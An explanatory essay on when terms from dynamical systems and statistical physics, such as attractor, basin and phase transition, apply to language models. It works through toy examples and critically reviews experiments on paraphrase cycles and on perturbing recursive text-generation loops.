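# When dynamical-systems language about language models is warranted and when it misleads

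## What attractors, basins and phase transitions are, and how to test for them

Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of how things, such as planets or fish populations, change over time under a rule. Statistical physics studies how huge numbers of small parts, such as water molecules, together produce abrupt changes such as freezing. Language model researchers have borrowed terms from both fields. They write that a conversation has an attractor, that a model has fallen into a basin, or that an ability arrived through a phase transition. These terms have exact definitions, but only some of the claims about language models meet them. Other claims use the terms to mean little more than that a change was sudden or that a behavior tends to persist.

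### Where a language model has a state

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below, using a fixed set of numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has one long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to.

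To produce text, a program samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it and runs the model again. A temperature setting controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. The weights are set earlier, by training, which repeatedly adjusts them in a direction that lowers the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A starting number called the seed determines all the random choices in a training run or a sampled output, so reusing the seed should reproduce the run or output.

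The state of a system is the information needed, together with the update rule, to predict what happens next, or at least the probabilities of what happens next. The update rule turns one state into the next, and may be deterministic or involve chance. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states. The state of a thrown ball consists of its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a ball at head height may be going up or coming down.

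Three processes involving language models have a state in this sense. When a model extends its own text, or two models converse, the state is the text in the context window (the text a model can take in at once), and each step adds a token or a turn. Within a single pass through the model, the state is the full set of residual-stream vectors, and each step is one layer. During training, the state is the weights, plus any running averages the training program keeps, and each step is one update.

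A model's layers, its training and a chat all depart from the textbook dynamical system, in which the rule stays the same from step to step and nothing interferes from outside. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the steps end after some dozens of layers, while the theory describes long-run behaviour. Training keeps taking in new data, and a chat takes in whatever the user types. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, accept systems that are "effectively autonomous", meaning that over the period of interest the outside input holds steady and does not favour some of the candidate states over others. That is a sensible standard for language models too, but it has to be checked case by case.

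Many graphs in this literature have no time axis. A researcher who samples from one model at twenty temperatures, or tests ten models of increasing size, is comparing separate systems. A steep rise in the resulting curve may be a phase transition, but no state moves along the curve, so it is not a trajectory and does not show anything entering a basin.

### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and return to after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up there. Let the state be a single number x, and let the rule be

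x → x + 0.5(x − x³).

From 0.1, the state moves to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. After these eight steps it is at 1 for most purposes, and it stays there. From −0.1, it goes through the same values with a minus sign and ends at −1. So 1 and −1 are attractors. Zero is also a resting point, since the rule sends 0 to 0, but it is not an attractor, because the slightest nudge sends the state away from it. Zero is the boundary between the two basins.

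If the state is resting at 1 and we push it down to 0.2, it is back above 0.99 six steps later. If we push it to −0.2 instead, it goes to −1 and stays there long after the push ends. These two pushes give stronger evidence of an attractor than watching the state stay at 1, however long we watch.

This happens because the slope of the rule determines whether small distances grow or shrink. The slope is about 1.5 near zero, so each step multiplies a small distance by about 1.5. Near 1, small distances almost vanish because the slope is close to zero. For a state made of many numbers, the same check uses a table of slopes called the Jacobian. A resting point is attracting when small deviations from it shrink in every direction.

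In this toy system, a push from 1 to 2 lands on −1 at the next step, so the basin of 1 does not include every positive number. Zero is the only boundary between the basins for starts between about −1.73 and 1.73. Beyond that range, the two basins alternate in bands. A state that starts at exactly √5, about 2.236, jumps to −√5 and back forever. An attractor that repeats a fixed sequence of states is a limit cycle, and if the sequence has two states it is a 2-cycle. But the cycle between √5 and −√5 is not an attractor, because a state nudged inward from it ends up at 1 or −1, and a state nudged outward runs off to infinity.

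Researchers can run such checks on a real model if they have access to the state and the rule. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports one for a model that writes by cleaning up random noise over many steps, feeding its earlier guess back in. The experimenters stopped the process partway, held everything but the feedback fixed, and applied a simplified version of the feedback map 200 times. At the start, one application changed the feedback by 11.6 per cent of its size; by the end, the change was about 0.009 per cent, averaged over five seeds. So the frozen loop settles on a resting point. In actual generation everything else changes too, and this result doesn't show whether the running model ever reaches that point.

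### What noise does, and why repetition proves little

Sampling adds randomness to the rule, which changes what an attractor can be. Suppose the toy map also gets a random kick at every step. If no kick is ever larger than 0.19, a state that starts at 1 always stays positive, because the rule's pull toward 1 is strong enough to offset even repeated kicks in the negative direction. If kicks can be as large as 0.5, three in a row of that size can take the state from 1 to 0.5, then 0.19, then −0.22. The state then stays around −1 until a similar run of kicks in the other direction carries it back.

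A state like that, which lasts a long time but which the system eventually leaves, is metastable. Over a very long run, the share of time the system spends around each value settles into a fixed pattern called the stationary distribution, which is the same wherever the system started. Here it has two equal peaks, around 1 and −1. Khona and Fiete therefore loosen the definition of an attractor for noisy systems, so that a system started near an attractor tends to flow towards it and then stays around it for extended periods.

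Ordinary sampling from a language model resembles the large kicks, because every token has a probability above zero and any text can in principle turn into any other. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and on chance, and proves that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution. Strictly speaking, such a model has no separate attractors among its texts, although many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can bring true attractors back. The model can still have metastable states, which it eventually leaves, though this may take longer than anyone could wait. So for sampled text, "attractor" nearly always has to mean "metastable state", and the useful questions are how long the model stays in one and what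 makes it leave.

At temperature zero, a language model with a fixed context window is a deterministic system with finitely many states. Any such system must eventually revisit a state, and from then on it repeats what it did after the first visit. The model is therefore bound to loop, so observing that it does shows very little.

GPT-2, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10^4814 possible full windows. A random rule for moving from one window to the next would typically run for roughly the square root of that number of steps before repeating. The counting argument therefore can't explain why a model loops after a few hundred tokens, so looping that early is a real property of the model. It still doesn't show that nearby texts lead into the same loop, and they might not, as the toy map's cycle at √5 illustrates.

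### Phase transitions

The standard small example of a phase transition is an idealised magnet, the Curie–Weiss model. Picture N tiny magnets, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), where every pair has lower energy if the two point the same way. Statistical physics gives each arrangement a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), with E the energy and T the temperature. As Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, works out, at very high temperature this makes all arrangements equally likely, and at very low temperature only those with the least energy matter. Call the average direction of all the magnets m. With infinitely many of them, and in convenient units, m satisfies

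m = tanh(m/T),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

*Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) solves this by plotting the S-curve and the straight line together and finding where they cross. Above T = 1, the S-curve is shallower than the line at the origin, and the two cross only at m = 0. Below T = 1, the S-curve is steeper than the line at the origin but flattens farther out, so they also cross at one positive and one negative value of m. These two solutions are stable, and m = 0 becomes unstable. The stable value of m is 0 at T = 1.1, about ±0.53 at T = 0.9, and about ±0.96 at T = 0.5.

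Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity that someone varies. The average direction m is the order parameter, the measured quantity whose value distinguishes the two phases. As T falls below 1, m rises from zero continuously but with infinite initial steepness, reaching 0.17 at T = 0.99. A transition like this, where the order parameter is continuous but its rate of change is not, is called second-order.

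For a first-order transition, add an outside magnetic field h, so that m = tanh((m + h)/T). Hold the temperature at 0.5 and move the field from barely positive to barely negative. The stable m flips from about 0.96 to about −0.96 with nothing in between. *Statistical Physics* (2013), a short course for engineers, points out that this jump exists only below the critical temperature; at T = 1.1 the same sweep of the field carries m smoothly through zero. (Hohm's formal definitions use the free energy per magnet, a quantity from which one can compute the others. In a first-order transition its first derivative breaks down at the critical point, and in a second-order transition the second derivative does.)

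If we instead hold the field at 0.1 and lower the temperature from 1.1 to 1.0 to 0.9, m rises from 0.49 to 0.61 to 0.72, and its curve has no corner. Kochmański and colleagues note that even an arbitrarily weak field removes the critical point. This leaves a crossover, a change that may be fast but stays smooth however large the system is. On a plot with a few noisy data points, a steep crossover and a phase transition look the same.

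For a finite number of magnets, N, every quantity of interest comes from a finite sum of smooth terms, and Hohm explains that such a sum is itself smooth. Discontinuities appear only in the limit as N goes to infinity. At exactly T = 1, for example, the average size of m, ignoring its sign, is roughly 0.3 for a hundred magnets, 0.09 for ten thousand and 0.03 for a million, approaching the infinite system's value of zero. A phase transition is thus a change in an order parameter, or in its rate of change, that becomes discontinuous only in this limit.

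Finite systems can have phase transitions in practice. Hohm's example is a bucket of water freezing on a cold day. The bucket holds about 10^25 molecules, and because that number is finite, the water's properties strictly speaking change smoothly as it freezes. But the change is so sharp that nobody could tell it from a jump, and taking the infinite limit is the method for finding where such changes happen. A language model can be finite too, but its transition must get sharper as some relevant size grows.

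The equation m = tanh(m/T) also works as an update rule, with each output used as the next value of m. The rule has one attractor above T = 1 and two below, with zero as the boundary between their basins. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or kind of attractors a bifurcation. A bifurcation doesn't require a large system, since even a rule for a single number can have one. Quite a few claims about "phase transitions" would be easier to defend as claims about bifurcations.

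### The tests

Someone who claims that a language model has an attractor should be able to supply four things:

- a named state and a named update rule
- convergence from varied starting points
- return after a push
- a boundary that one can locate, beyond which a push leads somewhere else

These tests draw on neuroscience. Khona and Fiete list five predictions of attractor models. Activity should stay close to a small subset of the possible states and return there quickly after a disturbance, and that subset should stay the same over time and across conditions. The other two predictions concern circuits that keep a running total and the layout of connections between cells, and are less useful here.

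A mouse experiment they describe closely resembles the toy map. During a short delay before the mouse chooses between two actions, activity in a region of its motor cortex moves toward one of two end states. When experimenters disturbed this activity, the circuit sometimes corrected the disturbance. At other times, the activity jumped to the opposite end state and the mouse made the wrong choice.

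Khona and Fiete warn, however, that closeness to a subset of states and return after a push are necessary but not sufficient for an attractor. A system with no feedback can show both. For example, a device that outputs 3 for every input has perfectly concentrated outputs and erases every disturbance at once, but it has no loop to hold a state in place. Their decisive test is whether the same states persist when the input that might be producing them is removed. The head-direction circuit in rodents, an internal compass, passes this test. Its activity lies on a ring and returns to it after a disturbance, and the ring persists during REM sleep, when the animal is not looking at anything.

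A pass through a transformer's layers has no loop, so activations might cluster and resist disturbances whether or not the model has anything worth calling an attractor. A chat does have a loop, but the prompt usually stays in the context window. If a conversation returns to its old subject after an interruption, the cause may be an instruction in the prompt. To test this, as with the sleeping rat, one can delete the instruction and see whether the conversation still returns.

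Sampling also complicates the push, because two runs from the same start can end differently even when neither is pushed. The rate at which this happens is the stochastic floor, and a push has an effect only to the extent that it raises the rate above that floor. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) argues that claims about basins are more fragile for text loops than for systems where one can specify the change of state directly, because an observer can reach the dynamics of a text loop only through text and sampling. It recommends using the response to pushes to distinguish the possibilities.

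A phase transition requires a control parameter, an order parameter, and a change that sharpens with system size. Researchers usually identify the first two. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights character by character on a small file of Shakespeare and tracked the words it produced at successive points in training. Early on, several statistics, including average word length and the variety of words, shifted together as random fragments gave way to real words. They propose word-level coherence as the order parameter.

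The measure is well chosen, and the shift is presumably real, but the evidence comes from one size of model, so it can't distinguish a phase transition from a fast crossover. The shift is also plotted against training time, which makes it an event along a trajectory. A bucket of water may freeze over an evening, but the control parameter is temperature, not time. Hong and Hong themselves repeat a caution from a review by Bahri and colleagues that "phase transition" in deep learning is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime.

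The size test is harder to apply to language models than to magnets, where the meaning of N is agreed. In a language model, N could be the number of weights, the width of the layers, the length of the context window or the amount of training data, and anyone claiming a phase transition has to specify which. If the control parameter is itself model size, as in claims about abilities that appear when models grow, N must be something else, and it is often unclear what.

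### Whether a dynamical description explains anything

If tests show that a chatbot's conversations have an attractor with a basin and a boundary, we can still ask whether this explains why the chatbot talks the way it does or only redescribes it. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued since the 1990s about whether descriptions of this kind are explanations, largely using the example of a person wagging two fingers.

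Ask people to move both index fingers back and forth at the same slow rate and they settle into one of two patterns: the fingers mirror each other, or they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. As the pace goes up, the parallel pattern gives way to the mirrored one. When the pace comes down again, the mirrored pattern stays. In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Bunz captured all this in one equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

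dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. When b/a is above 0.25 there are two attractors, at 0° (mirrored) and 180° (parallel). Below 0.25 only the one at 0° is left. Haken, Kelso and Bunz called this a phase transition; with two fingers and no large-system limit in sight, it is a bifurcation.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took the equation as a showcase for a dynamical approach to the mind and compared such explanations to Newton's account of the planets. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, give three reasons why they count as explanations. The equation shows that the behaviour could have been predicted from local conditions and a law-like principle. It supports predictions about situations nobody has yet observed. Slightly altered versions of it also cover many different phenomena and so unify them.

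Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a behaviour only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. Otherwise the model only redescribes the behaviour. The phase φ is not a part of the nervous system, so on their view a model stated in terms of φ does not meet this condition. They also hold that prediction is not enough for explanation, relying on old counterexamples that Nolen (2013) sets out in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* before arguing against them. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. Similarly, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

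Others argue that an explanation can be both dynamical and mechanistic. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, concedes that the finger equation leaves it unclear why the law holds and when it will fail. But he gives two cases where the same mathematics does describe how a mechanism works, one on infants reaching for hidden objects and one on a simple simulated agent. *Moving parts* goes further and treats dynamical explanations in general as compatible with mechanistic ones, and the mathematics as a description of how the parts' activities unfold in time. Meyer (2020), in *The Non-mechanistic Option*, argues instead that some explanations involve no mechanism at all.

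The best case for that last view comes from Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. Some neurons begin firing slowly and speed up smoothly as the current into them rises. These neurons occur across the animal kingdom and differ greatly in their makeup. There are more than a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single cell typically uses over a dozen kinds of channel. In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell proved that every model in which firing begins through one particular kind of bifurcation can be transformed into the same one-variable equation. Ross argues that this theorem, together with the steps that strip away the detail, explains why such different neurons behave alike, and that a list of one neuron's parts could not explain this because other neurons have different parts.

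For language models, Kaplan and Craver's demand for a mapping seems too strict as a condition for using the word "attractor", but about right as a condition for using an attractor to explain behaviour. If the only evidence for an attractor is that the text keeps repeating, then "it repeats because it is in an attractor" only restates the repetition. The word starts to be useful when it leads to a prediction that somebody can check, e.g. how much of the text one has to change to break the loop. The mapping is also much easier to provide for a language model than for a brain, because anyone with a copy of the weights can inspect and alter every number in the model. Ross's defence may apply where models with quite different weights all do the same thing. But the explanation in her example depended on the theorem, and merely observing that many models behave alike would not explain why they do.

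The most explicit attempt to apply the whole vocabulary of dynamical systems to language models is "semiotic physics", which Jan K proposed in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. *A note on semiotic physics*, a companion piece by another participant in the same seminar, motivates the proposal by arguing that it is true but incomplete to say that a model predicts the next token, and more illuminating to ask what happens when the model runs repeatedly. Jan K defines a transition rule, which maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token, and an evolution operator, which samples a token and appends it. In an attractor sequence, small changes to the context hardly change the continuation, while in a chaotic sequence they lead to drastically different outcomes. An absorbing sequence is one that the model cannot easily escape.

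In the worked example, Jan K simulated a long series of coin flips by restricting an older OpenAI model, ada, to the tokens 0 and 1. The model was biased toward 0, and its flips depended on the earlier ones. After four or five identical results in a row, it kept predicting the same token with high probability, which makes an unbroken run of zeros far more likely than with a fair coin.

Readers showed that both of the proposal's propositions were false as first stated, and Jan K corrected them. Several readers also disputed the post's use of "state" for a single token and "trajectory" for the whole sequence. They were right by the definition given above, because the text in the window determines the next token's probabilities and, as the coin shows, the last token alone does not. Jan K acknowledges that the framework cannot yet answer in detail the questions the post opens with, such as why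 a model produces one completion and not another.

A reader raised a deeper objection in the comments, that treating a language model as a black box and cataloguing its trajectories would leave out most of what matters. In physics and most of dynamical systems theory, the rule is simple, and the puzzle is how running it for a long time produces complicated patterns. In a language model, the rule is itself enormously complicated, with billions of weights, and the patterns it produces are perhaps not much more complicated than the rule, so we want to understand the model itself.

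This is a strong objection to semiotic physics as a way to understand how models think. It is weaker against narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot left running for a week will end up somewhere strange, because answering that means studying the trajectory, however well one understands a single step. The reader also made the objection conditional on the cognitive work happening inside a single pass, and allowed that this might change if models came to rely on long written reasoning or on many models working together. Models now routinely do both, so more of the work happens between passes than in 2023, in text that the model wrote and then read back.

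## A model that repeatedly rewrites or continues its own text

In one of the simplest loops that can be built from a language model, the model paraphrases a sentence, then paraphrases its paraphrase, and so on. The state is the current text, and the update rule is "paraphrase this". The model receives only the latest version, so earlier versions can influence the next one only through that text.

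Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own text, the wording mostly alternates between two versions, although even a short sentence has a vast number of acceptable paraphrases.

### The paraphrase cycle

Eight models each paraphrased 1,000 human-written English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model produced ten candidates, and the one it gave the highest probability became the input for the next round. Follow-up experiments used 300 paragraphs instead of sentences, and a smaller set of runs used Chinese.

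One of the sentences is about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" to keep 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, it wrote that the filibuster "acts as a protection" to stop them from "overpowering" the minority. In round 9, it went back to "serves as a safeguard" and "dominating". The round 9 text differs from the round 7 text only in having "a simple majority" instead of "a majority", a change made in round 8.

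To measure this, Wang and colleagues use the edit distance d, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. If Tᵢ is the text after round i, their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), taken from round 3 to the last round.

A τ of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. Scores for English sentences include 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text and its direct paraphrase are about 0.68 apart. If texts two rounds apart differed that much, τ would be about 0.32, well below all of these scores.

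But a high τ can mean either a 2-cycle or a text that has stopped changing. If a model stops changing the text after a few rounds, each text from then on is identical to the one two rounds earlier as well as to the one just before it, so τ is close to 1.

The distance between neighbouring rounds distinguishes a frozen text from a 2-cycle. Wang and colleagues plotted the distance between every pair of rounds in a grid, with darker squares for smaller distances. Their grids alternate between light and dark because even rounds resemble other even rounds and odd rounds resemble other odd rounds, but the two groups differ. A frozen text would give a uniformly dark block. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* makes the same distinction with a single number, the average distance between neighbouring texts minus the average distance between texts two steps apart. This number is zero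 for a frozen text and positive for a 2-cycle.

### Why two versions

The previous section showed that a fully deterministic paraphraser must eventually loop, but that doesn't explain why the cycle has two steps or appears within 15 rounds. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that paraphrasing is invertible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B.

Invertibility makes a return to A possible but doesn't guarantee it, since A is only one of many good paraphrases of B. The model must also be much more likely to produce some wordings than others. Suppose two wordings of a given meaning are the most likely, with one ahead of the other. When asked to reword the first, the model has to change something, so it writes the second, and it returns to the first when asked to reword that.

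Their measurements are consistent with this account. They measured how likely the model was to produce each text from the previous one, and how likely it was to produce the previous text from the new one. At first the backward step was unlikely, because the model would rarely have produced the original human sentence. After several rounds it was about as likely as the forward step, and the ten candidates had become much more alike.

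Better evidence comes from changing the rule. When they showed the model the previous paraphrase as well as the current one, so that the new text had to differ from both, the loop settled into a cycle of three. The favourites picture predicts exactly this, because the model now needs a third wording before it can reuse the first. (The state in this version is a pair of texts, since the current text alone no longer determines what comes next.)

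The evidence that invertible tasks in general favour cycles is weaker. Wang and colleagues tried four other tasks on paragraphs and found a τ of 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style, against 0.80 for paraphrasing. In the translation and style tasks, the instruction alternates, so the output alternates by design, and the scores show only that the text settles down from one round trip to the next. Polishing and simplifying aren't obviously invertible, since we wouldn't expect simplifying a text a second time to make it complicated again. The study also has no comparison with a task that clearly can't be undone.

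### How robust the cycle is

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of breaking the cycle. The alternation persisted when they picked one of four differently worded instructions at random in each round. It also persisted when they switched among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B during a run, so these models must tend to produce many of the same wordings. A long instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.

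Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made successive versions differ more but did not remove the alternation, and higher settings produced nonsense. This is weaker evidence that the alternation is robust if the program was still keeping the most probable of ten candidates, because that choice removes much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds. Periodicity fell when the program picked a candidate at random instead, so keeping the most probable one contributes to the cycle.

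They also changed 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect (τ fell from 0.77 to 0.73), while random insertions and deletions lowered τ to 0.66 and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycle evidently persists despite repeated small disturbances. A cleaner test would be to disturb the text only once and check whether it returns to the same two versions.

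The answer probably depends on whether the disturbance changes the wording or the content. Paraphrasing can undo a change of wording, but it is supposed to preserve content, so added content gets carried forward, as the word "simple" did. Sentences with different meanings likewise end in different pairs. So if the 2-cycle is an attractor, it is one only with respect to wording. Similarly, activity in the rodent compass circuit returns to the ring after a disturbance, but not necessarily to the same point on it. One could test this directly by checking whether several paraphrases of one sentence all reach the same pair, which Wang and colleagues do not report doing.

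### One model, two instructions

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compares two loops that used the same model with different instructions. The model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0.8. Both loops started from the same sentence, about music's power to connect people, and ran for 50 steps. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

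Tacheny compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts, with similar meanings getting similar lists. On a scale adjusted to match human judgements of similarity, each text in the rewriting loop scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the one before it, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive texts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2.

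Tacheny then searched each run for clusters, which are stretches where each text resembles the one before it and stays close enough to the average, apart from brief exceptions. Tacheny treats the centre of a cluster as an attractor. The search found one, two or five clusters in the rewriting loop, depending on how much spread it allowed, and none in the negation loop at any setting. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory.

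The label "exploratory" does not seem to fit the full text of the negation run, which Tacheny prints. The run moves from music to the philosophy of mind within three steps and soon reaches the nature of reality. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered text describes reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered text describes it as fixed, objective or ordered. This is a 2-cycle in meaning, which Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict, because negating a claim twice gives back something like the original. Tacheny's search could not have found this cycle, because a cluster requires neighbouring texts to be similar and here each text contradicts its neighbours.

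The rewriting run also alternates between two phrases from step 3 to step 13. The odd-numbered sentences have music "bridge cultural divides" and the even-numbered ones have it "transcend cultural boundaries". Then the pattern breaks, and the wording keeps changing until the end. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so switching between them barely changes the embedding.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, which ran very similar loops on GPT-4o-mini, labels paraphrasing "oscillatory" and summarising-and-negating "absorbing". Tacheny describes the summarising-and-negating loop as never settling, but this later study describes it as settling most firmly. They disagree largely because they use different measures. Tacheny's cluster search detects texts that stay close to their predecessors, while the later study also counts how often a run returns near a point it visited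 more than three steps earlier, which an alternating run does constantly.

Whatever the right labels are, the two instructions made the same model behave very differently. The evidence is one run of each, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that swapping models mid-run leaves the paraphrase cycle intact. An attractor in such a loop is therefore a property of the whole loop, including the instruction and the rule for what the model sees next, not just of the model.

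### Pushing a settled loop

Pawel Kaplanski's *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* disturbs each loop once and tracks the effect, whereas Wang and colleagues disturbed their loops in every round and Tacheny only observed. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continues a text, adding about 600 characters per step. The model receives the last 12,000 characters at each step, so that window is the state. At step 15 of a 30-step run, the program replaces the model's output with 5 to 400 tokens of other text, and the loop then continues undisturbed.

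Kaplanski tracks each run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of its text at each step and sorting these embeddings into 12 clusters, which stand in for basins. Each pushed run has an unpushed twin that starts from the same text. The simplest measure, raw switching, is the share of pushed runs that end in a different cluster from their twins.

At 400 tokens, raw switching is 67 per cent, which makes the loop look easy to redirect. But the stochastic floor is 35 per cent, since that is how often two unpushed runs from the same start end in different clusters. Subtracting it leaves a net switching rate of 32 percentage points. (Net switching could never exceed 65 points, and the practical maximum is lower, since even a push that completely scrambled the ending would sometimes leave a run in its twin's cluster by luck.)

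The headline dose of about 40 tokens, or a couple of sentences, is where raw switching reaches 50 per cent. Because the floor is 35 per cent, the push has to add only 15 points to get there. The 40-token estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens. The runs started from only five families of prompts, and these behaved differently. In a smaller experiment with ten runs per dose, switching on philosophical prompts rose from 10 per cent at 20 tokens to 90 per cent at 200, then fell to 50 per cent at 400, while switching on emotional prompts never exceeded 40 per cent.

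A run may end far from its twin for reasons other than the push, and a run that the push did move may come back. Kaplanski therefore adds two measures of persistence. Both require a visible jump, meaning that the run is in a different cluster right after the push than right before it. The looser measure, source-basin escape, also requires the run to end outside the cluster it left. The stricter one, destination-coherent persistence, requires it to end in the cluster it jumped to.

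At 400 tokens, 69 of 200 runs jumped. By the end, 32 of them were in the cluster they had jumped to, 13 were back in their old cluster and 24 were somewhere else. So the strict measure gives 16 per cent and the loose one 28 per cent. (The paper's summary puts the loose figure at 36 per cent, which doesn't match these counts.)

| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net of the floor | Jumped and ended in the new cluster |
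|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Judging by the last column, 400 tokens seem to redirect this loop about one time in six. A researcher who reported only the first column would conclude that they redirect it two times out of three.

### Limited and full memory

Kaplanski repeated the experiment with full memory, letting the model see everything since the start of the run, and raised the dose to as much as 3,000 tokens.

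| Inserted tokens, full memory | Jumped | Jumped and ended outside the old cluster | Jumped and ended in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

Here the loose measure passes 50 per cent at about 400 tokens and the strict one at about 1,500. With limited memory, neither measure reaches 50 per cent at any tested dose. Kaplanski's explanation is that the limited window drops the inserted text 10 to 15 steps after the push, and that the model then drifts back to what it would have written without it.

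The figures don't fit this explanation well, although text can't affect the loop once it has left the window. At 600 characters a step, the 14 steps after the push add about 8,400 characters. A 400-token insertion is about 1,600 characters long, so it should still be inside the 12,000-character window when the run ends. The text that has dropped out by then is from before the push.

The jump rates are also puzzling. At 400 tokens, 34.5 per cent of runs jumped with limited memory and 68 per cent with full memory. Yet Kaplanski measures the jump at the push, and the memory limit doesn't start to cut the text until about step 19 or 20, so the two loops should behave alike until then. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two analyses drew their cluster boundaries differently. Among the runs that jumped, memory made almost no difference to where they ended. With limited memory, 81 per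 cent ended outside their old cluster and 46 per cent ended in the new one, compared with 78 and 43 per cent with full memory.

The experiment has no limited-memory runs above 400 tokens for comparison, so the high persistence at 1,500 tokens may come from the size of the push and have little to do with memory. Forgetting may still protect a loop from lasting redirection, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

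### When the push replaces the state

The effect of the memory rule is much clearer in loops where each new text replaces the old one, as in paraphrasing. Kaplanski pushed these loops the same way, by replacing the model's output at step 15 with other text. In the paraphrase loop, 92 per cent of runs switched after an 80-token push and 98 per cent after a 200-token push. In the summarise-and-negate loop, the rates were 90 and 92 per cent.

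Replacing the output of one of these loops amounts to starting a new run, because the output is the loop's entire state. The run is in a different state immediately afterward by definition, so the only empirical question is where it goes from there. A paraphrase loop that receives a text on another subject will go on paraphrasing that text. This makes the loop look extremely fragile, but the test is like moving the state of the toy map from the previous section to an unrelated number and reporting that it did not return. The number of tokens is a poor measure of how far the state has moved.

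Kaplanski's remedy is to show the model the inserted text for one step but keep the model's own output as the next state. Switching then falls to 32 per cent at 80 tokens and 18 per cent at 200 in the paraphrase loop, and to 18 and 12 per cent at the same lengths in the summarise-and-negate loop. The study reports a stochastic floor, the rate of switching due to chance alone, only for the continuation loop, so it is unclear whether the insertion caused any of the remaining switches.

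The same comparison in the continuation loop gives a much smaller drop, from 54 to 40 per cent at 80 tokens and from 70 to 36 per cent at 200. The starting rates are lower because the inserted text is added to a long existing text instead of replacing it. Both reduced rates are close to the 35 per cent floor, so there is little sign that text the model sees only once has a lasting effect. Each of these percentages comes from just 50 runs.

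### A dip that faded

In the full-memory table, the strict measure falls from 51 per cent at 1,500 tokens to 32 per cent at 2,000, then rises to 41 per cent at 3,000. This could mean that some basins hold runs less well than others, and that the 2,000-token pushes send runs into those basins.

Kaplanski tested this by extending the runs from step 29 to step 79 while keeping the clusters fixed. The dip, measured as the difference between the rate at 2,000 tokens and the average of the rates at 1,500 and 3,000, shrank from 14.3 points to 3.9, and the 95 per cent interval for the later figure includes zero. About half of the original dip also disappeared when Kaplanski recorded the new cluster three steps later. Right after a large push, the last 4,000 characters are mostly inserted text, so the cluster a run seems to have jumped to reflects the insertion more than what the model wrote afterwards.

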